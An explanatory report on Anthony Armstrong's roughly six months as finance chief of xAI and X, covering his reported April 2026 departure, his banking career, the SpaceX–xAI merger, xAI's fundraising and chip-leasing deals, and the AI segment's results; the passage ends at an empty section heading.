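# Anthony Armstrong's six months as xAI's finance chief and his departure in April 2026

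## What was reported in April 2026, and which companies were involved?

On 9 April 2026 The Information, a subscription news site covering the technology business, reported that Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer (CFO) of xAI, had left. xAI is Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker, had taken the job about six months earlier, in October 2025. He also ran the finances of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, because xAI owned it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had bought xAI in February and was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

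### The report and its sources

The Information attributed the news to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and described the exit as part of a wider wave of senior departures. Reuters reported the story the same day, citing The Information, in Juby Babu's *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports*, which noted that xAI had not immediately replied to a request for comment. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, asked xAI whether Armstrong had left and whether it had appointed a successor, but xAI answered neither question.

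The number of news stories makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One outlet had two sources, and the others repeated its story, crediting it but adding no sources of their own.

The Information later made the claim more firmly. In an organisation chart of SpaceX and xAI, last updated on 7 May 2026, it stated without attribution that Armstrong "left in April". The chart comes from the same newsroom, so it is not a second source, but it does show that the outlet stood by its story four weeks later, after xAI and SpaceX had had time to object.

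There is also some reason to trust The Information's sources. The day after the Armstrong story, its *SpaceX's $5B Loss, OpenAI Stargate Shakeup* (2026) presented exclusive figures showing a $5 billion loss at SpaceX. SpaceX did not publish its accounts until 20 May, when they showed a net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Someone with access to SpaceX's numbers was evidently helping The Information that week, though it may not have been either of the people who told it about Armstrong.

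SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the document that a US company must file before selling shares to the public, lists three executive officers as of 1 May: Musk, the company's president Gwynne Shotwell, and its CFO, Bret Johnsen. Armstrong's absence from the list is only weak evidence that he had left, since the finance chief of one subsidiary might never have qualified for it.

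Armstrong, Musk and SpaceX appear to have made no public statement about the departure, and no exact date has emerged. If the organisation chart is right about the month, he left in the first nine days of April. Without the chart, even the month would be uncertain, because departures are sometimes reported well after they happen. Mike Liberatore, Armstrong's predecessor at xAI, reportedly left in late July 2025, but his departure was still news when Estrada (2025) wrote about it for Fortune on 5 September.

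The first accounts of Liberatore's exit also relied on anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025) then gave firmer confirmation, reporting that within two weeks he had a new job at OpenAI. No similar news about Armstrong has come to light.

The start of Armstrong's tenure is almost as poorly documented as its end, so "six months" is an approximation. The Financial Times first reported his appointment in October 2025, citing several people familiar with the matter, and xAI and X did not immediately comment when Reuters asked. The one visible sign was an xAI logo beside his name on X, which marks employees, according to National Technology News' *xAI and X appoint Anthony Armstrong as finance chief*. The same article repeated the Financial Times' finding that he had already been working with xAI for several weeks before the formal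 appointment.

The departure is very likely real, because the claim was specific and easy to deny, and apparently nobody denied it. The reason for it is unclear, since neither Reuters nor CFO Dive relayed any explanation from the two sources beyond the mention of other exits.

### Two mergers in ten months

xAI changed owners between Armstrong's arrival and his departure in April 2026. A year earlier, X and xAI had been separate businesses. Musk controlled all of the companies throughout.

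xAI bought X on 28 March 2025. Musk announced the deal in a post on X and gave the prices himself, as Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, reported. He put xAI at $80 billion. He put X at $45 billion including its debts, and subtracting $12 billion of debt left $33 billion for its shareholders. Together that makes about $113 billion, the figure that CFO Dive used for the combined business when Armstrong joined it. The merged company took the name XAI Holdings, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025).

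The deal was all-stock, so X's owners received shares in the combined company instead of cash. In such a swap, the ratio between the two valuations matters more than their level because it determines how much of the merged company each company's owners get. At Musk's valuations, X's shareholders would have received roughly 29%.

Neither a stock market nor bargaining between unrelated parties set those prices. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the $45 billion was no coincidence, since it was $1 billion more than Musk paid for Twitter in 2022. An xAI investor who asked not to be named said that Musk had not sought investors' approval. Ortutay (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* that both companies were private and did not have to publish their finances. Outsiders therefore had little means of checking the figures.

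The second merger came on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, and X along with it. A person familiar with the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that SpaceX gave its staff the combined figure of $1.25 trillion in a memo. Reuters called the purchase the largest merger or acquisition on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of Mannesmann in 2000.

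This was also a share swap. Investors got 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. A Reuters source expected the combined company to price its shares at about $527, which would make an xAI share worth about $75.50. Some xAI executives could take cash instead, at $75.46 a share. It is unknown whether Armstrong had that choice or used it.

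The merger valued both companies more highly than before. SpaceX had been valued at $800 billion in a recent sale of shares by insiders, and xAI at $230 billion in November 2025. At the merger prices, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the enlarged company. The combined value of xAI and X had more than doubled in ten months, from $113 billion to $250 billion, though Musk again controlled both buyer and seller.

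Because the same owner controlled the companies in both mergers, SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI and X, including for periods before it owned them. Its $4.9 billion loss for 2025 therefore includes xAI's results from Armstrong's first months there, before he worked for SpaceX.

SpaceX now calls the unit SpaceXAI, and Musk said in the autumn of 2026 that it would become SpaceXSI but did not set a date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

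### Timeline, March 2025 to June 2026

- **28 March 2025:** xAI buys X.
- **Late July 2025:** Liberatore reportedly leaves as xAI's CFO.
- **October 2025:** The Financial Times reports that Musk has made Armstrong CFO of both xAI and X.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI. The same month The Information reports that Armstrong answers to Johnsen, SpaceX's CFO.
- **12 March 2026:** Musk writes that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he is rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).
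- **1 April 2026:** SpaceX files confidentially for its IPO.
- **9 April 2026:** The Information reports that Armstrong has left.
- **4 May 2026:** SpaceX splits each share into five. A price of $527 before this date corresponds to about $105 after it.
- **20 May 2026:** SpaceX makes its IPO filing public.
- **11 June 2026:** SpaceX prices its shares at $135, according to Axios' *SpaceX shoots 19% higher in first day of trading* (2026).
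- **12 June 2026:** Trading begins, and the shares close at $160.95. SpaceX has raised some $75 billion, the most in any IPO up to that date, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

### What a finance chief does, before and after a takeover

Armstrong kept his title after the February merger, but the role changed. SpaceX's description of Johnsen's work is a fair summary of a finance chief's full job. Johnsen leads the finance organisation, sets long-term financial strategy, oversees internal financial operations, and deals with "the financial community", meaning banks, investors and analysts.

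At an independent company that spends heavily, raising money can take up much of a finance chief's work. When Armstrong got the job, Shawn Cole, president of the executive search firm Cowen Partners, expected it to involve large-scale fundraising, a clean-up of X's balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes) and aggressive capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), according to Banking Dive. Babu, citing the Financial Times, noted that Armstrong also had to steer X back to financial stability after advertisers had left.

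The finance chief of a subsidiary usually has a narrower job than the parent's CFO. The subsidiary's finance chief closes its books each month, forecasts its cash needs, watches its costs and reports the figures to the parent. The parent's CFO combines them with figures from the other units, decides how the group will borrow, and presents the result to investors. Investors in the June offering bought shares in SpaceX and could not buy shares in xAI separately. US securities law also requires the principal financial officer of the company selling the shares to sign the registration statement, and anyone who signs can be sued if it contains serious misstatements. At SpaceX that officer was Johnsen, so Armstrong's post did not require him to sign.

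In April Cole described the change in similar terms, telling CFO Dive that the exit could signal a shift from fundraising "toward a more divisional CFO" concerned with reporting, operating discipline and readiness for the IPO. Cole is a recruiter and cited no inside knowledge of xAI. Some of the qualities he thought the company might now want, such as credibility with public investors and experience of investor relations, are more relevant to the parent company's CFO than to a division's.

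It is also unclear how much of the CFO's job Armstrong held. According to SpaceX's filing, Musk was xAI's president, treasurer and chief executive from the merger with X until SpaceX bought the company, a period that included Armstrong's first four months or so as finance chief. A treasurer normally manages cash and borrowing, which are a large part of what a CFO oversees. Musk's title may have been a formality, since founders of private companies often hold several offices on paper.

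## Who is Anthony Armstrong, and why did Musk hire him?

Armstrong spent most of his career advising companies on mergers and takeovers. Published accounts of his career list no job before xAI as a finance chief or in charge of a company's books. Musk appears never to have explained the choice in public, so his reasons can only be inferred from Armstrong's record, the state of the two companies and how the previous finance chiefs left.

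### Banking, Qatar and Twitter

Armstrong has a bachelor's degree from Colorado State University and an MBA from Northwestern, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk names Anthony Armstrong as xAI’s new CFO* (2025). He began at the investment bank Bowles Hollowell Conner and moved to Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, which merged with Credit Suisse First Boston in 2000. At Credit Suisse he led the mergers business in the western Americas from Los Angeles. His work there included hostile bids, in which the target's board opposes the takeover. In March 2009 the bank made him head of mergers for the Middle East and North Africa, based in Dubai (EMEA Finance, 2009).

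A year later he joined Qatar Holding, an investment arm of the Qatari state, and oversaw its purchase of the London department store Harrods, a deal on which his old bank advised, according to the Financial Times' *Qatar has credit in the bank* (2011). The Revolving Door Project's *DOGE Agent* (2025), a hostile profile from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, puts the price at $2.3 billion. It criticises the deal because allegations of sexual assault against the seller, Mohamed Al-Fayed, were already public in 2010, and it quotes an expert who told the BBC that Qatar's checks seemed "not adequate". The quoted criticism does not name Armstrong.

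Armstrong was back at Credit Suisse by July 2011 as co-head of mergers for the Americas, if the dates in the online career profile *Anthony Armstrong*, from Comparably, are right. In 2015 he briefly ran Credit Suisse's technology banking in the Americas before leaving for Morgan Stanley. Rivals then hired away much of the rest of the team, according to Crowe's *One of the top tech banking teams on Wall Street*.

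Armstrong was head of global technology mergers and acquisitions at Morgan Stanley. Bankers in that job advise a buyer or seller on price, terms and tactics, and usually earn most of the fee only if the deal closes. Armstrong advised the games company Activision Blizzard on its sale to Microsoft and worked on the chipmaker Broadcom's purchase of the software company VMware. MergerLinks' *Top Technology Bankers in North America* ranked him first for 2020, with four deals worth £77.4 billion, and MergerLinks ranked him first again for 2021, with four worth £40.5 billion. With so few deals, one very large one can decide the order. A Morgan Stanley colleague came second in 2020, also with four deals, so Armstrong's ranking probably depended partly on the bank. Still, he was at or near the top of his field when Musk set out to buy Twitter.

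His exact part in that $44 billion purchase is hard to establish. Reports agree that he advised Musk, but most give no further detail. The detailed accounts feature Michael Grimes, then Morgan Stanley's head of technology investment banking. In *Elon Musk's Go-To Banker Is Back in Action for the SpaceX IPO*, Driebusch and Peterson credited Grimes with helping Musk strike the deal, and a person involved told them that Grimes had his team work in "minutes and hours" instead of days. Musk called the whole Morgan Stanley team "truly excellent" in text messages that a court later released, but Euromoney's *Verbal tipping with Elon Musk* also singled out Grimes as the banker Musk relied on. Armstrong seems to have been a senior member of the team but not its leader.

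### Three months in government

In early 2025 Armstrong followed Musk to Washington, where Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Armstrong became a senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency.

Armstrong reportedly had more influence than his title suggested. Two sources told Reuters that Musk allies including Armstrong informally oversaw the agency, though Chuck Ezell was officially its acting director. Ezell disputed this in a statement to Reuters, saying the agency had acted under his leadership (*White House installs Trump loyalists at federal HR agency*). The New York Times had called Armstrong the most empowered of Musk's allies there, and CNN reported that he told staff the goal was to shrink the federal workforce, according to the Revolving Door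 Project.

During those months, OPM emailed all federal workers a buyout offer, which took the White House chief of staff by surprise. It then sent a second email demanding that they account for their previous week's work. Reuters did not report what part, if any, Armstrong had in either email.

He left in April 2025, OPM confirmed to the Washington news site NOTUS. Some profiles written when he joined xAI skip this period. Storyboard18, for example, described him in October as though he were still at Morgan Stanley. The public record also doesn't show what he did in the five months or so between OPM and xAI. NOTUS reported that two other Musk associates had returned to Musk's companies after leaving government, but did not say where Armstrong had gone.

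### The appointment

The Financial Times reported Armstrong's appointment on Monday 6 October 2025. One of its sources said xAI had formally named him CFO only in the previous few days, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Picks Morgan Stanley Vet As xAI CFO*. He had already been working there for several weeks, so he must have started around September, soon after the public learned that xAI had no finance chief.

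Armstrong was chosen to repair X's finances. The newspaper described him as a close lieutenant of Musk's, including during Musk's months in Washington, Tanna reported for Reuters.

Until then xAI and X had separate finance chiefs, even though xAI had owned X since March. Armstrong replaced both of them after they left in quite different ways.

### Mike Liberatore at xAI

Liberatore was an operator, a finance executive who had risen by running budgets and accounts inside companies. He had spent almost nine years at Airbnb, most recently as vice-president of finance and corporate development, and had served as CFO of several business units, according to Estrada. He joined xAI in April 2025.

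Accounts of when Liberatore left vary a little. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 3 September, put his exit around the end of July. Bloomberg's *XAI’s CFO Leaves Musk’s AI Venture Three Months After Taking Job* (2025) confirmed through Bloomberg's own sources that he had left, but took the month from the Journal. The Financial Times wrote that he and xAI's general counsel, Robert Keele, left within a week of each other, and dated Keele's exit to early August. Liberatore wrote on LinkedIn that he had lasted 102 days, working seven days a week in the office and more than 120 hours a week. If 31 July was his 102nd day, he started on Monday 21 April. Monday is a natural day to start a job, so the end of July looks right.

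At first nobody reported a reason. Two weeks later, Saeedy and Jin (2025) reported in the Journal article *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing* that several executives had left after clashing with Jared Birchall and John Hering, two advisers who oversaw xAI's daily operations on Musk's behalf. According to people familiar with the matter, executives complained that there was no formal chain of command. Some thought the company's financial projections were unrealistic. They also questioned why Excession, the family office that manages Musk's private wealth, was handling some of xAI's cash and accounting.

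Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, called any suggestion that the finances were improper "false and defamatory" and said that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them. A person close to xAI told the Journal that the company had full confidence in its projections.

The Journal's story may explain why Liberatore quit, but Gizmodo's *What’s Driving the Turnover at Musk’s AI Startup?* pointed out that the Journal did not identify which of the departed executives had made the complaints. A Financial Times article of 30 September, which ran in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025), did name him. People with knowledge of the matter said that Liberatore was among executives who clashed with Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and tough financial targets. One of these people called him "a capitalist" who nonetheless "does stuff the right way". No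 comparable testimony ties him personally to the questions about Excession and the accounts, although a finance chief would be an obvious person to ask them.

Armstrong's next job was as OpenAI's business finance officer, overseeing billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure and reporting to its CFO, Sarah Friar, Bloomberg reported on the day he started. Several articles also got this job wrong. CFO Dive wrote that he had taken OpenAI's top finance job, and its sister site, Banking Dive, repeated the error in a shorter version of the article.

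### Mahmoud Reza Banki at X

Banki, previously finance chief of the streaming service Tubi, joined X in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Musk's X taps former Tubi executive Banki as CFO* (2024). CFO Dive noted that he appeared to be the company's first publicly known CFO since Musk took over in 2022 and fired Ned Segal.

His exit is the better documented of the two because he announced it himself. On 9 October 2025, three days after the Financial Times story, he wrote on LinkedIn that with X improved and the merger well under way, "my job is done here". He said he had overseen the refinancing of $12.5 billion of debt, improved revenue and costs, and helped more than double X's valuation before the merger, according to Malik (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Finance Chief At X Confirms Exit Less Than A Year*.

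Departing executives rarely criticize their own work, and the valuation is poor evidence for his claims because Musk set the merger price for both sides. But the basic explanation is plausible, since a merged company has little use for two finance chiefs and no report of a quarrel involving Banki has surfaced. His post also corroborated part of the Financial Times' story, which until then had relied on unnamed sources.

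### A banker or an operator?

Cole, the recruiter CFO Dive consulted on both Armstrong's arrival and his exit, thought the appointment made sense. He said many companies were going back to CFOs with operating or accounting backgrounds, but AI companies still prized investment-banking training because these companies had so much infrastructure to finance. He added that Musk readily borrows to buy and expand companies.

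xAI did need money. It was reportedly seeking about $20 billion when Armstrong arrived. A former banker knows what lenders will ask for, can compare competing offers and can design a borrowing structure that an ordinary corporate treasurer might never have seen. That said, xAI had already managed to raise large sums with an operator in the post. Liberatore had helped it bring in $10 billion during his three months, half of it debt that Morgan Stanley arranged, according to Verdict. Musk did not need to hire a Morgan Stanley banker to get Morgan Stanley's help.

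Armstrong's knowledge of X's debt was also somewhat useful. Much of that debt dated from the purchase he had advised on, so he knew why X owed it. But Banki had overseen a refinancing by October 2025, so some of the terms Armstrong remembered from 2022 would have been out of date.

Musk probably hired Armstrong mainly because he trusted him. Armstrong had already worked for Musk on a contested takeover and in a contested government job. Like Birchall, Musk's money manager, he had also worked at Morgan Stanley. If the Journal was right that executives kept clashing with Birchall and Hering, a finance chief whom Musk's circle already knew would have looked much safer than another outsider. This is inference, since nobody has reported how Armstrong and Birchall got on.

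Cole saw the appointment as part of "a familiar Musk pattern" of promoting trusted dealmakers. Musk's earlier finance chiefs at these companies do not fit that pattern very well. Banki came from Tubi and Liberatore from Airbnb, and neither was a banker from Musk's network. It seems more likely that Musk tried an operator at xAI, which ended badly within four months, and then turned to someone he knew.

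The case against Armstrong concerns the less visible half of the job, which is producing accurate accounts and maintaining the controls that prevent errors and fraud or catch them early. Mergers bankers read other companies' accounts and build forecasts from them, which would have helped Armstrong judge xAI's projections, but they do not normally produce accounts or answer for them. The complaints in the Journal's story, about who was in charge and who handled the cash and the accounting, largely concerned this half of the job. If those complaints were fair, hiring someone on good terms with Musk's advisers might have ended the arguments without fixing the problems behind them.

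A company can cover such a gap by putting a strong controller, who runs day-to-day accounting, under the CFO. CFO Dive did not mention who held that job at xAI in its coverage of the appointment.

Johnsen, to whom Armstrong would later report at SpaceX, had the opposite background. He studied accounting at the University of Southern California and spent about a decade at Broadcom. He started there as controller for several business groups, according to The Global Treasurer's *SpaceX Names Bret Johnsen as CFO* (2011), and became corporate controller and principal accounting officer, according to socalTECH's *SpaceX Names CFO* (2011). As principal accounting officer, he was responsible for the listed company's accounts. Musk hired him in May 2011, fifteen years before SpaceX listed, and said he wanted Johnsen to put in place the "financial standards and processes" that SpaceX would need if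 it ever went public, in a statement carried by Satellite Today's *SpaceX hopes new CFO can help accelerate potential IPO* (2011).

Johnsen also had some dealmaking experience. As CFO of the chip company Mindspeed Technologies during the 2008 financial crisis, he restructured its debt, sold patents and raised cash by issuing shares, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen quietly engineered its historic IPO*. Armstrong had handled far larger transactions, but he came to xAI without accounting experience comparable to Johnsen's.

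## What finances did he run?

When Armstrong took over, xAI's business was small but growing fast. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent more than $30 on investments such as data centres for every dollar of revenue. X had much larger sales but was still recovering from the loss of advertisers.

### The position he inherited

The best view of xAI's finances at that point comes from internal documents that Bloomberg reviewed. They show a net loss of $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million for the three months to 30 September 2025, according to Bloomberg's report in The Irish Times, *Musk's xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss*. These results can hardly be attributed to Armstrong, because the quarter ended less than a week before the news of his appointment and xAI had no finance chief for part of it.

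Revenue had nearly doubled in a quarter, and gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) had risen from $14 million to $63 million. But xAI was missing its own targets. In June it had told investors it hoped for $500 million of revenue in 2025, and by the end of September it had a little over $200 million. To reach the goal, it would have needed almost three times the September quarter's revenue in the final quarter.

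Costs were off target too. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) is a rough measure of whether the daily business pays for itself before the cost of equipment and borrowing. xAI had forecast an EBITDA loss of $2.2 billion for all of 2025 but had already lost $2.4 billion by September. That lends some support to the executives who, before Armstrong arrived, reportedly thought the company's projections unrealistic.

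xAI also spent $7.8 billion in cash over the nine months. The Irish Times gives almost the same figure for cash that went "on investments", so the $7.8 billion probably covers data centres and equipment and leaves out the daily losses.

No outsider has confirmed these numbers. RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion* reports that Reuters could not immediately verify them and that xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies", without disputing any particular figure. The Irish Times and RTÉ both compare the loss with an earlier quarterly loss of $1 billion, but The Irish Times assigns that loss to the first quarter of 2025 and RTÉ to the second, so it is unclear how quickly the loss was growing.

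### The investor call

xAI's executives discussed the September results with investors on a call, which Bloomberg reported in January 2026. It gave investors a chance to hear from two new leaders, Armstrong and Jon Shulkin, the chief revenue officer. Shulkin was a partner at Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that had backed xAI, and had taken the xAI post late in 2025.

Shulkin told investors that xAI was focusing on AI agents and other software. These would feed into "Macrohard", Musk's name for a software company run entirely by AI, and eventually into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The executives indicated that xAI had the resources to keep spending aggressively. They had not yet released the year-end results but described them as positive.

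Bloomberg's sources did not quote Armstrong, and neither he nor Shulkin responded to its questions. The call is one of the few known times Armstrong appeared before investors as finance chief. The accounts SpaceX later published show heavy losses for 2025, so "positive" must have referred to something other than profit, perhaps revenue growth.

### The $20 billion share sale

xAI (2026) announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. The investors included Valor, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, along with two technology suppliers, Nvidia and Cisco. The sale valued the company at $230 billion.

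The announcement left out how much each investor had paid and whether any of the money was debt, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. Accounts that SpaceX published later show that xAI had issued $13.5 billion of a new class of preferred stock by 31 December 2025, and issued another $5.9 billion early in 2026. Holders of preferred stock get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. The two amounts total $19.4 billion, so almost all of the money was equity, and about two-thirds of it had come in before the announcement.

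Armstrong can take only part of the credit for the $20 billion sale. On 19 September, before his appointment, a person familiar with the deal said that xAI had raised over $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). That was probably the first part of the same sale, because SpaceX lists the price of every class of xAI preferred stock, and none falls between the previous class's $36.56 and the $75.46 that the new investors paid. If so, investors had paid or promised around half of the money before he formally became CFO. No published account describes what he did to bring in the rest.

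The new investors made no quick profit on the merger a month later. They had paid $75.46 a share, the same cash price that SpaceX offered eligible current and former xAI employees in February.

### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla agreed in January 2026 to buy another $2 billion of the same preferred stock, although a non-binding proposal to invest in xAI had failed to win enough shareholder votes in November.

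Tesla's investment in xAI needed regulatory approval, and SpaceX bought xAI before the waiting period ended. Tesla's right to xAI shares became a right to SpaceX shares, which it received on 12 March. By then SpaceX had owned xAI for more than five weeks, so the investment never funded xAI as an independent company.

Tesla was also one of xAI's suppliers. xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025, about a quarter of what Tesla then agreed to invest in xAI.

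### How the chip vehicle worked

xAI also obtained chips without paying the full price up front. It did this through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to borrow money and own assets. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that arranged the loan, described the first deal on 7 January. It worked like this:

1. Valor raised a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure. Nvidia was its anchor investor, and many of Valor's institutional investors joined.
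2. Funds that Apollo manages led a $3.5 billion financing for it. The purchase cost $5.4 billion, which left about $1.9 billion for the fund's own investors to provide.
3. The fund bought computing equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and became its legal owner.
4. A subsidiary of xAI rented the equipment on a "triple net" lease, under which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.
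5. The rent covers the debt and gives the fund's investors a cash payment each quarter. They also keep whatever value the chips have left at the end.

xAI's subsidiary must pay $6,986 million over the life of the first lease, according to SpaceX. That is about $1.6 billion more than the equipment cost, and the fund still owns the chips afterwards. In return, xAI could spread the payments over years.

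Leasing appeals to a young company because it leaves more cash for other uses, as Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips* explained. But xAI still paid $885 million in rent before the end of 2025, less than three months after signing the lease. It paid Valor another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026, by which time there was more than one lease.

A second vehicle followed in February 2026, again with $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity. Apollo's summary of the terms, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, lists a fixed interest rate of 7.375% and a maturity date of 18 February 2031. Interest would be about $258 million in the first year if no principal were repaid. The lease lasts five years and costs xAI's subsidiary $6.633 billion in total, $353 million less than the first lease. SpaceX, which had bought xAI by then, guaranteed the rent. This helped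 the debt earn an investment-grade rating, which indicates a low risk of default. The guarantee may explain the lower cost, but the leases may also differ in other ways. SpaceX agreed a third lease with Valor on 24 April, after Armstrong had reportedly left.

Both vehicles still added debt to the accounts. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If the lease is too much like buying the equipment in instalments, US accounting rules do not treat the deal as a sale, and the company must keep the equipment on its books and record the money as a loan. This happened with xAI's chips, which stayed on its books although Valor's fund legally owned them. SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of debt for the first lease at the end of 2025, and $9.0 billion for the first two by the end of March.

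The same few companies had several roles in these deals. Valor owned xAI shares and managed the fund that rented chips to xAI, and one of its partners was xAI's chief revenue officer. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, was a SpaceX director, so SpaceX had to disclose the leases as related-party transactions. Nvidia made the chips, invested in the fund that bought them and owned shares in xAI. These overlaps make it harder for an outsider to judge whether the rent was fair, though they are not improper in themselves. A finance chief would normally be expected to make sure the rent was fair.

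A former banker should be good at this sort of financing, but Armstrong's part in it is undocumented. xAI signed the first lease on 12 October 2025, six days after the Financial Times reported his appointment. Bloomberg had reported in September that xAI wanted $3.5 billion of debt for data centres, the amount Apollo later provided. So the plan probably existed before he had the title, although he was already working at xAI by about then. The second lease, signed in January and amended in February, fell entirely within his tenure, so it is more likely to be his own work.

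### Results during his tenure

Armstrong's six months roughly covered the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX's filing does not show the last quarter of 2025 separately, so January to March 2026 is the only full quarter of his tenure with separate figures. The figures below are for SpaceX's AI segment, which combines xAI and X.

| AI segment, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
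|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 1,679 | 3,568 | 771 | 1,493 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 347 | −1,237 | −112 | −609 |

The $107 million in Bloomberg's documents excludes X, which supplied substantially all of the segment's revenue as recently as 2024, so it isn't comparable with these figures. On a like-for-like basis, the segment's revenue grew by 12.5% in a year. Comparing these figures with the $107 million would wrongly suggest that revenue had grown more than sevenfold in six months.

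The losses are not comparable either. The $1.46 billion loss Bloomberg reported was a net loss, after interest and tax, whereas SpaceX gives the segment's operating loss, before both. SpaceX also excludes employees' share awards and restructuring costs from its adjusted EBITDA. Those exclusions and X's own earnings probably explain why the whole segment's adjusted EBITDA loss for 2025 was $1.2 billion, when xAI alone had reported an EBITDA loss of twice that by September.

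Chips caused much of the deterioration. The segment's research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025. Higher depreciation on chips, the part of their purchase cost recorded each year over their useful life, accounted for $1.7 billion of that increase. Cloud computing and data-centre costs added $1.4 billion, and staff and overheads made up most of the rest. Compared with the average quarter of 2025, revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was barely higher, but the operating loss was more than 50% larger.

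Armstrong was responsible for little of this. Depreciation comes from earlier purchases, and xAI had bought many of those chips before he joined. The 2025 loss also included $487 million to settle with former Twitter employees who lost their jobs in the cuts that began in 2022.

### How long would $20 billion last?

How long xAI's new $20 billion would last depended heavily on the pace of construction. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $7.8 billion, or about $870 million a month. At that rate, $20 billion would last about 23 months. Bloomberg's sources said in January that xAI was investing less than $1 billion a month, and Bloomberg concluded that the new money would presumably last a year or more.

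In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of SpaceX's $10.1 billion total. At that rate, nearly $2.6 billion a month, $20 billion would run out in under eight months.

Including X matters much less for capital expenditure than for revenue, because X needs little new equipment. The segment's capital expenditure was only $463 million in 2023, when xAI had barely started. SpaceX's ownership of xAI for two of the three months is a more serious problem, because an independent xAI might not have built so fast.

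Still, spending had probably sped up before the merger. The segment's capital expenditure for 2025 was $12.7 billion. Subtracting xAI's $7.8 billion leaves as much as $4.9 billion for the last quarter, or about $1.6 billion a month. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different accounts. Some of the increase may also reflect the chips Valor's fund paid for.

The example leaves out several things that would shorten the time:

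- **Daily losses.** If the $7.8 billion covers investments only, adding the $2.4 billion EBITDA loss cuts the 23 months to under 18.
- **Interest and rent.** xAI and X together had about $17.5 billion of older debt until SpaceX repaid it in March, and the chip leases required cash as well.
- **Unpaid bills.** At the end of March, SpaceX as a whole owed $10.6 billion for property and equipment.
- **Money already spent.** xAI had received most of the $20 billion by the end of December and may have used some of it.

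The estimates also leave out things that would make the cash last longer. xAI had some cash before the sale, X brought in revenue, and further chip vehicles could pay for equipment that xAI would otherwise have had to buy. So neither 23 months nor eight is a forecast. But even at the slower rate of spending, Armstrong would have needed to look for more money within about a year, since a company cannot safely wait until its cash is gone.

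### Did X's finances recover?

The original reports said only that Armstrong's task was to stabilise X's finances. Some headlines credited him with having done so, but the advertising figures do not suggest that he had completed the task.

X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 as advertisers left, then rose by $116 million in 2025, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Armstrong was formally in charge for only the last three months of 2025, so Banki, X's finance chief for most of that year, has a better claim to credit for the improvement.

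Advertising revenue then fell again, to $343 million in the first quarter of 2026, down 23% from $443 million a year earlier. The drop in that one quarter erased most of the previous year's gain. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its advertising platform, which it said had temporarily affected sales. That is plausible, but the explanation comes from a document meant to sell shares. Lawsuits that began in January over sexualised images made with Grok might also have put advertisers off, though SpaceX did not cite them.

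Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $177 million over the same period, more than making up for the lost advertising revenue. SpaceX does not report separate figures for the two products, so it is impossible to tell whether X itself was growing or was declining while Grok grew.

Advertising is also an imperfect test of a finance chief, who neither sells the ads nor rebuilds the platform. Debt is a fairer test, and X's debt position improved while Armstrong was there. Its expensive loans were gone by March 2026, but SpaceX borrowed the money to pay them off.

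## How did the SpaceX merger change his job?

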